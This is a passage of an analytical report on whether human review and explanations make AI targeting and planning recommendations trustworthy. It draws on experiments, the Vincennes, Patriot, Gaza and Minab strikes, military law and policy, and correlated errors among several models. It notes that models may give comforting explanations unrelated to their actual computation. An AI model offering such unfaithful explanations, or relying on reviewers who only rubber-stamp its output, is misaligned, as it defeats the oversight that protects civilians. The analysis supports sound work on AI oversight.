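The participants in these experiments, where identified, were students, strategy-game players or people recruited online. None of the experiments reports results from serving officers. The nine officers who graded CADET's battle plans judged the plans' quality, not whether an explanation helped them find a bad one.

Officers might do better than students. They know what a plan normally contains, so they may notice a missing reserve or an impossible timetable without help. But their knowledge could also make them harder to persuade when the software is right. The West Point cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did, and a commander with 20 years' experience may change them even less often. An explanation that helps a student follow a simple weighted sum may be of little use to an officer who disputes the weights.

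None of the experiments appears to have tested sound plans that experts at first took for mistakes, such as AlphaGo's move 37. In the Army and Australian vehicle experiments, the participants knew the criteria for a good choice, and the wrong recommendations were wrong because the system had overlooked or miscalculated something. The Oregon players looked for flaws, so the experiment rewarded them for finding fault with the agent. An assessor who writes down the move they expect before seeing the agent's move may be more likely to report a brilliant but unusual move as a flaw.

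Researchers could test this directly by collecting plans that experienced officers reject at first sight and running each one many times in at least two separately built simulators to find out which are good. Other officers would then judge the plans, some with an explanation and some without. If the explanations raised acceptance of the good plans without raising acceptance of the bad ones, they would have helped officers judge unfamiliar plans. The experiment would be expensive, and its results would depend on the simulators' accuracy, but it would address the case where commanders are least able to rely on their own experience.

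## What has wartime use shown about human review of machine recommendations?

Four wartime episodes show people reviewing machine output with lives at stake, under conditions that no experiment can fully reproduce. But nobody can rerun them with a different display to see whether the decisions would have changed. The quality of the evidence varies. Official inquiries reconstructed the shooting down of an airliner in 1988 and of a British jet in 2003. Accounts of targeting in Gaza rest largely on anonymous officers, and the Pentagon has not released its report on a 2026 strike that hit an Iranian school.

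| Episode | Time for each decision | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Official US investigation |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Official British inquiry |
| Gaza, from 2023 | About 20 seconds | Anonymous Israeli officers, whose account the army disputes |
| Iran, 2026 | 86 seconds | A commentator's arithmetic |

### What the Vincennes's computers recorded

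The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. In the US Navy's official investigation, Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) compared the crew's reports with the data tapes from Aegis, the cruiser's combat system.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
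| Altitude shortly before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | A code in a mode that civil and military aircraft both use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The crew therefore believed that a fighter was diving towards them, but the tapes show an aircraft climbing along a commercial route. The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had left his equipment set to the airport's position after the airliner departed, so he may have picked up a reply from a military plane on the ground.

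The Vincennes is a poor example of people rejecting a machine's correct advice, because the crew had correct data but no advice. Aegis measured the aircraft's movements and recorded its transponder code, but people had to decide what the aircraft was. The crew first treated it as "unknown, assumed enemy", as they did other aircraft leaving that airport. Kahn and colleagues go further than the investigation's findings when they claim that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

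Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. He blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack they expected. The display made this easier because the large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude from a small panel, then compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

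A better display might well have changed this decision. An arrow showing a steady climb takes a second to read, and it would have contradicted the reports of a dive. The Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress, which produced a prototype that plotted each aircraft's recent path and listed the evidence for and against it being a threat. Still, one officer told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning before he fired.

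### One minute at a Patriot battery

Patriot is a US air-defence system that can track, classify and fire at targets largely on its own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado (2004) found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading towards them. They sent a signal that should trigger an automatic reply from a friendly aircraft, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

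Listing the reasons for the recommendation would probably have made the mistake more convincing, because the object was in fact descending towards the battery and had not replied. It might have been more useful to tell the crew what the battery lacked. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the transponder modes, and much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the traffic around them. The software's criteria were also broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

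The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But a crew that waits may be killed if the missile is real, and no explanation could have removed that risk.

In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software. The board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If every sortie had passed a Patriot radar, misclassifying one in 4,500 as a missile would have produced as many false missiles as real ones. The earlier threat score had the same baseline problem.

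In the Hornet case, there was hardly any human review to improve. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a commander ordered the launchers to be ready in response to what looked like a ballistic missile. The commander had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known account of AI targeting in Gaza is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It describes the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected members of militant groups. At one stage Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army approved Lavender after a check on a sample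 found it was right about 90 per cent of the time.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served only as "a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man. Officers reportedly did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. The IDF described what its analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they say happened, so the two accounts are partly about different things.

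Later reporting supports the officers' general account but not the specific figure of 20 seconds. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that Israel had weakened its safeguards for civilians and used flawed methods to find targets. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the 7 October 2023 attack but maintained that it followed the law. The Washington Post reported the same month that senior Israeli officers had argued about whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

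If the officers' account is right, an explanation on the screen would have made little difference. They told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers because their communications resembled those of militants. An explanation such as "marked because of his contacts" would be accurate in these cases, but a reviewer would still need to find out the man's job, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

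The time pressure in Gaza also differed from that at the Patriot battery. The analysts faced no incoming missile, so the army could have given them longer to review each name. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly a month for 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The time available therefore depended partly on how many targets the army chose to approve and how many people it assigned to the work.

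### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. The newspaper's sources said both the US and Israeli militaries were using Palantir's Maven. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that General Michael Kurilla, who previously led Central Command, said the command had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours.

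Accounts of what the language model Claude did are less consistent. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. Lyngaas's sources say tools like Claude flag potential targets for commanders. The two accounts may differ only in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it. Neither account describes what reasons, if any, the officers saw.

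The 86-second figure comes from a War on the Rocks commentary, which divides a day by a thousand strikes. This would be the review time per target only if one team handled every target in turn and did all the work that day. Twenty teams working at once would have almost half an hour for each target, and staff can prepare fixed targets such as bases well in advance. Better evidence of haste comes from people familiar with the Pentagon's internal review, who told Bloomberg that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

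### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT.

The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that Central Command had set the missile's coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the school as a military target. Officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called a common human error. Military Times reports that former officials who spoke to Semafor blamed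 "humans — not AI" and the outdated data that people had fed to Maven.

A later Bloomberg investigation, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, attributed a larger role to AI. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the officials blamed old intelligence, rushed preparation, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

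These accounts are compatible. The software may have worked as designed while people relied on it for a check that it did not perform. If so, staff showed a form of automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. However, the evidence comes from anonymous officials, and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It is also not publicly known whether Claude processed any information about the site.

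Evidence that the building had become a school was not hard to find. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Targeting officials reportedly used imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images, and nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy.

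A completely faithful explanation of why this site was on the target list would have cited the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification, and it could still have been useless. Replay would not have helped either, because the analyst's note was not among the facts Maven could remove or change.

Showing the age of the data might have helped more. Officers are supposed to check old entries against newer imagery, and a line reading "site last verified seven years ago" would have given them a reason to do so. But Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that reliance on outdated imagery was common. If hundreds of targets carry the same warning, a hurried officer will soon ignore it. The software would probably have to hold back the oldest entries until someone had checked them. As a hypothetical example, if it held back 50 of 1,000 targets and each took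 an hour to check, checking them would take 50 hours of staff time, which a large headquarters could supply in a day.

Human review also requires people to do it, and according to Zee News, no member of the civilian harm mitigation teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Telling the remaining staff that Maven did not check whether its sources were current might have helped them more than any reason for the recommendation, because it would have corrected their mistaken belief about the system.

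Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might rule it out. It has reportedly found some anomalies. The Decoder's article on the strike mentions a similar idea from targeting experts, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Both could catch errors that a list of reasons would miss, because they look for evidence against the target. They could also worsen the problem if staff assume an unflagged target has been verified, especially since there are no public figures on how many errors the new function misses.

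The Pentagon has not yet published its account of the strike. Independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April 2026, according to KEYT. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In October, The Straits Times reported that officials considered the report almost complete but planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

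### Whether a human decision is also a review

Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, Cooper said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI that supports the process of striking targets and AI that controls it.

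This position is somewhat persuasive. Nobody has shown that software launched the missiles at Minab, and armies made similar errors long before they had language models. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

Critics reply that a person can make the final decision without having reviewed anything. Witnesses brought this argument to Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. Oliverio reports that they warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made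 with AI.

The critics have the stronger argument, because the four episodes show that a human decision guarantees little. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire, and officers approved the target in Minab, but none of them had an accurate picture of the target. In Minab, someone could have obtained one by looking at a recent photograph. Cooper's point about speed also weakens his case, because reducing hours of work to seconds may remove the time in which somebody would have looked.

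The War on the Rocks commentary accepts that current methods of review cannot keep up and proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could focus reviewers' limited attention on the doubtful targets. But staff would then be relying on a second machine, so an army would need to test how many bad targets it misses before shortening any human check.

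Outsiders can judge such a system only if the military records what the system did. Fogarty could correct the Vincennes crew's account because Aegis had stored its data on tape. According to Tech Policy Press, the Department of War was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Without that information, investigators cannot check whether an explanation was faithful or whether anyone read it.

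## Must a commander understand a recommendation before acting on it?

The law of armed conflict does not require commanders to know how a computer reached its recommendation. But they must find out about their targets, and with some recommendations they can hardly do so without knowing the reasons.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant rules appear in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts similar basic duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate.

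How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. A Patriot crew with one minute can check very little, while a staff planning next week's strike can order a new photograph.

Courts judge commanders by the information available to them at the time. In the Galić case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive casualties. A commander can therefore be wrong without breaking the law. But a commander who never looked at an available photograph would struggle to argue that they had made reasonable use of the information.

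Suppose software identifies a warehouse as an ammunition depot and recommends bombing it. The commander needs to know which observations point to ammunition, how old they are, who is likely to be nearby and what destroying the building would achieve. The commander also needs to know how often the software wrongly identifies depots in similar conditions. None of this requires knowing how the model computed its answer. Commanders have long relied on radars whose circuits they could not describe, because they knew roughly when radars fail. If the screen shows only "ammunition depot, 90 per cent", however, the commander has nothing to check and needs access to the evidence, which an account of the computation would not provide.

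Weighing civilian harm is different, because a commander cannot check the answer against a photograph. Software that labels a strike "proportionate" has applied some rate of exchange between civilian lives and military advantage. A commander who accepts the label without knowing the rate has left the judgement to whoever designed the software. It would be safer for the commander to take only the casualty estimate from the software and personally weigh it against the military advantage.

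The law regulates the military merits of a plan much less strictly. A commander may choose the northern bridge on a hunch. But each attack in the plan needs a purpose. If the software's plan includes destroying an electricity substation that supplies a hospital, and nobody on the staff can tell how this helps the crossing, the commander cannot identify the military advantage and has nothing to weigh against the harm to the patients. A plan that nobody understands may be lawful if it endangers only soldiers, but a commander could hardly justify the parts that endanger civilians.

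### What current policies require

Government policies come closer to requiring explanations, but several of them rely on the word "appropriate" where a definition would be more useful.

| Document | Relevant wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binds the Pentagon; covers weapon systems |
| Pentagon AI Ethical Principles (2020) | Relevant staff should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology | Pentagon policy, which the directive applies to weapons |
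| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | Binds US agencies; gives outsiders no right to enforce it |
| NATO's AI principles (2021) | AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment by NATO members |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Methods, data and documentation should be "transparent and auditable" | Not legally binding |

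Directive 3000.09 is the best known of these, but it has limited relevance to a system like Maven. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, according to Breaking Defense, and software that only advises a person is not itself a weapon. The directive also requires weapons to perform well under realistic conditions and their users to act with "appropriate care", according to the Pentagon's summary. The 2023 revision added the ethical principles and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported at the time. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons could already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

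The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been made public by early October. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

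NSPM-11 does not mention explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition without anyone understanding its advice. Targeting doctrine is moving in a similar direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The revision acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

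A bill before the US Senate would go further than any of these policies in one respect. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill would write the phrase about human judgement into law and require autonomous weapons to record "target selection data and logic". These records would help an investigator after a strike, although it is unclear what would count as a neural network's logic.

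The 2023 declaration also calls for training so that people who use or approve military AI understand its capabilities and limits. That training concerns the system in general, and none of the wording in the table clearly entitles a commander to the reasons for a particular recommendation.

### The case for requiring an explanation

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the law already depends on explanations. A commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information the system based it on and how that information was weighed. The difficulty is greatest with civilians who join in the fighting. They lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but international law has no agreed definition of direct participation, so soldiers must decide honestly on the facts. Software that marks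 a man as a fighter because of his phone contacts has applied its own definition, and a commander who doesn't know that definition cannot judge whether it is acceptable.

Sullivan also holds that neural networks work so differently from human thought that mathematics could not make them intelligible. If he is right, no one can fully explain the computation. His legal argument still supports a demand for the evidence and criteria behind a recommendation, which people can read. He criticizes recent policy for moving away from explainability. NATO's revised strategy recommitted the alliance to its principles but set no goal for explainability, and the 2023 declaration does not use the word.

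Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), two researchers at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that armed forces need to know how the software they buy works, because hidden assumptions can fail in war. One common optimisation method assumes that small changes in the situation produce small changes in the outcome. That assumption could be disastrous at a river, where a ford that is passable after 20 millimetres of rain may be impassable after 25. Someone who knows about the assumption will distrust the software's advice near such thresholds.

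The person who understands the system need not be the commander. Lindelauf and Meerveld want armed forces to develop their own experts, and suggest contracts that let trusted government staff audit a company's system without opening it to the market. Engineers could find the smoothness assumption months before a battle and write a one-line warning about it. Lindelauf and Meerveld also note that explainability often gets worse when the data differ from those used in training, so explanations may be least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, when commanders most want them.

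The ICRC wants users to be able to "understand and challenge" what the software produces. To challenge it, users need more than an explanation. They also need a second source to compare it with, enough time to do so, and the freedom in practice to disregard the advice. An officer who sees exactly why the software marked a building, but has 20 seconds and a quota to meet, is not much better off than one who gets no explanation.

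### The case against a general requirement

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), cautions against overrating explainability. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, or only simple AI that is easy to explain. When a system is opaque, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and repair it, and that users benefit more from learning to work with it. He also worries that an explainable system will seem safer than it is. Some support for this worry comes from experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. But his argument applies better to weapons than to systems that give advice, because someone deploying a weapon mostly needs to know how it behaves, whereas an analyst reviewing a list of targets has to decide about each one.

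A different objection is that people cannot explain their own decisions either. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the word pairs. The hint studies of language models have much the same design and a similar result.

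In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly left them with the picture they had rejected. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

Kovite's military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983. He gave good reasons, including that an attack with only five missiles was implausible and that ground radar had not confirmed the warning. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects that he relied mainly on that feeling.

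Demanding a kind of self-knowledge from software that no officer has would be unfair. But a commander has other grounds for trusting an officer, including shared training, the officer's past decisions and the fact that the officer can be punished. Petrov's reasons were also useful whether or not they caused his decision, because someone else could have checked the radar.

Kovite argues that explainable software could be easier to correct than people are, and points to the 2015 US strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, one of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, which assumed the point in question. Kovite thought a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning. That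 now looks too optimistic, because language models can write a fluent argument for whatever conclusion is already in the material they are given.

### Hill and Blair's alternative to explanation

Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, believe that commanders will have to act on plans they cannot understand. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) begins with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. General Grant proposed to leave his supply lines, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

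Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that look reckless. They think it will surpass people in some kinds of strategic judgement, because it can find faint patterns in huge amounts of data and can learn by playing against itself, without picking up human habits. The more creative a plan is, the harder it will be to understand at first, as with AlphaGo's move 37. Asking the system for its reasons won't help much, since it may produce a comforting story unrelated to the computation. Hill and Blair compare this to a parent telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Even an accurate explanation would take too long to verify in a fast battle. Commanders would then have to choose between following advice they don't understand and losing to an enemy who follows such advice.

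Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. The commander is justified in acting on an answer if the systems agree on it, and a person investigates if they don't. Artillery units already work in a similar way, firing only when independently calculated firing data match within a set tolerance, then watching where the first rounds land and correcting their aim. Hill and Blair think that without such checks, people supervising fast systems will either approve everything or slow the systems down to human speed.

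The argument for the proposal is weaker than it seems, but the proposal has merit. It gives reviewers a reason to examine some recommendations more closely than others, and it does not depend on a machine's explanation of its own output.

Sherman understood Grant's Vicksburg plan well but thought it too dangerous. A staff can investigate this kind of disagreement about risk by comparing the plan with a safer one in simulation. The simulations might show, for example, that the plan wins in dry weather and loses in rain, and the staff can learn this without reading the AI planner's internal values. There is often time to do this, since a campaign like Vicksburg lasts months. Decisions that take seconds, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile, rarely call for a creative campaign plan.

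Checking for agreement between systems may also screen out the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. The more original a plan is, the less likely a second system is to propose it independently. A brilliant plan from one system would therefore cause disagreement and go to a human reviewer who, by Hill and Blair's own account, cannot understand it. Since a good plan is often easier to recognise than to find, one remedy would be to have the other systems evaluate the plan instead of proposing their own.

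The artillery comparison is also incomplete, because two crews that calculate the same firing data confirm only the arithmetic. If the observer reported the wrong map position, both calculations will send the shell to the same wrong place. Gunners discover such errors by seeing where the first round lands, but when two AI systems disagree, their answers can be checked only against each other.

### How much agreement is worth

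The value of agreement between AI systems depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is a military target, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a shared fault, such as an outdated database, misleads all three models in 5 per cent of cases. If each model's overall error rate is still 10 per cent, each is wrong in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. Even if those remaining errors are independent, all three models are wrong together in about 5 per cent of all cases.

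| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared fault in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 808 |
| The models disagree, so a person reviews | 270 | 142 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 50 |

When the models agree, they are wrong about one time in 730 in the first column and about one time in 17 in the second. The shared fault also makes them agree more often, in 86 per cent of cases instead of 73, so a commander who took frequent agreement as a good sign would be reassured by the less reliable set of models. Adding models would barely help, because even with ten of them the shared fault would still produce 50 unanimous errors.

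Checking whether the models agree is still useful in the second column, where it catches half of the 100 errors a single model would make per 1,000 cases. But an army shouldn't expect it to catch 99 of every 100 errors.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, but shared faults are common. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs written separately to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models have a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

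Human sources can also agree and be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The sources may not have been fully independent, since soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see the enemy in any movement. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

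Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors if they rely on the same data. Three models from three companies would probably all have accepted the old military label on the school in Minab if they had read it in the same database. An army could measure how often its systems share errors by planting false entries in a test database and counting how many of them every system accepts.

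The staff would also have to define what counts as agreement between courses of action. Artillery has a numerical tolerance, but it is unclear whether two plans agree if both use the northern bridge and one crosses six hours later. A definition that is too loose would hide important differences, and a strict one would send nearly every plan to a person.

### Measured performance and the DASH experiments

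Commanders who don't understand a system's recommendations could still trust it because it has worked well in tests. The US Air Force collected some such evidence in 2025, in three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In the second, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon system for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

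Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave a less flattering account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action. The software produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of them would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

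Subtle errors take a long time to find when AI produces 6,000 solutions an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the Air Force says a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, 600 of the 6,000 solutions would be invalid. An expert who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check an hour's output.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel planned more complicated operations, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

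This is an impressive result, but the comparison was unequal. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and the company behind the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate a tool's ability. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

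The third experiment also may not show that the tool's earlier mistake, choosing the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions, had been corrected. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The tool might therefore have had few chances to repeat the mistake.

The public accounts do not include how many plans the evaluators scored or how they decided a plan was valid. If they compared plans with accepted tactics, a high score is evidence that the software plans like a competent officer. It would not support a plan that competent officers find absurd, and Grant's plan might well have failed the test.

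Good tests could still justify a great deal of trust in systems that do narrower tasks. If a system identifies 300 vehicles in a row correctly, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. That confidence applies only to similar vehicles, sensors and terrain. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performance "under given conditions".

A test score is also the same for every recommendation in the group it describes. A commander who knows only that a system has a 97 per cent record can either accept all of its advice or reject all of it. The law doesn't allow commanders to accept all of it when a check is feasible. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so a good record doesn't excuse anyone from looking at a photograph of the building to be attacked.

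### Limits, first steps and training

CSET recommends safeguards that do not require anyone to read a model's reasoning. Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which staff may use a system, and change its settings as conditions change. Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Each unit should renew its certification regularly and have a "Responsible AI officer" who records the system's flaws and the users' mistakes, much as military safety officers record accidents.

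Limits are probably the easiest of these to enforce. An army that has tested a vehicle detector in open desert can switch it off in cities. But somebody has to know which differences from the test conditions matter. The detector may work well in a new desert but fail when the enemy starts covering its tanks with carpets.

Commanders can also begin with a reversible step. In the earlier variation on the river crossing, the northern plan succeeds 65 per cent of the time if the enemy reserve moves south, and the southern plan succeeds 55 per cent of the time whatever the reserve does. If the reserve has a 60 per cent chance of moving south, a commander who has to choose in advance does best with the southern bridge. If the brigade can feint and wait at a fork in the road to see what the reserve does, it can then take the better bridge, which raises its chance of success to 61 per cent (0.6 ×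 65 + 0.4 × 55).

The commander doesn't need to know how the software found the northern plan to do this, but must know what the plan depends on, because otherwise nobody would think to watch the reserve. Waiting may also lose the element of surprise or expose the column to artillery, and the gain here is only six points. No first step makes a bombing reversible, so this argument is of little use for strikes except as a reason to keep watching the target.

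Training helps if it includes the system's failures. In the Mars-landing experiment, participants who had studied the task context were better at spotting the conditions in which the AI went wrong. Staff would learn to stop checking the software if it were always right in exercises.

Senior officers appear to care about several of these grounds. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when it was subject to international oversight. These results help predict which systems officers will accept, but they don't show whether those systems deserve the trust.

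### The first weeks of a new war

When a war against a new enemy begins, no AI system has a track record in it. CSET warns that AI tends to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from its training data. The enemy will also use deceptions it has held back until then. Peacetime test scores are still useful for judging how well a system calculates things like fuel and range, but they are much less useful for judging how well it identifies disguised vehicles, and of very little use for judging how well it predicts what an enemy general will do.

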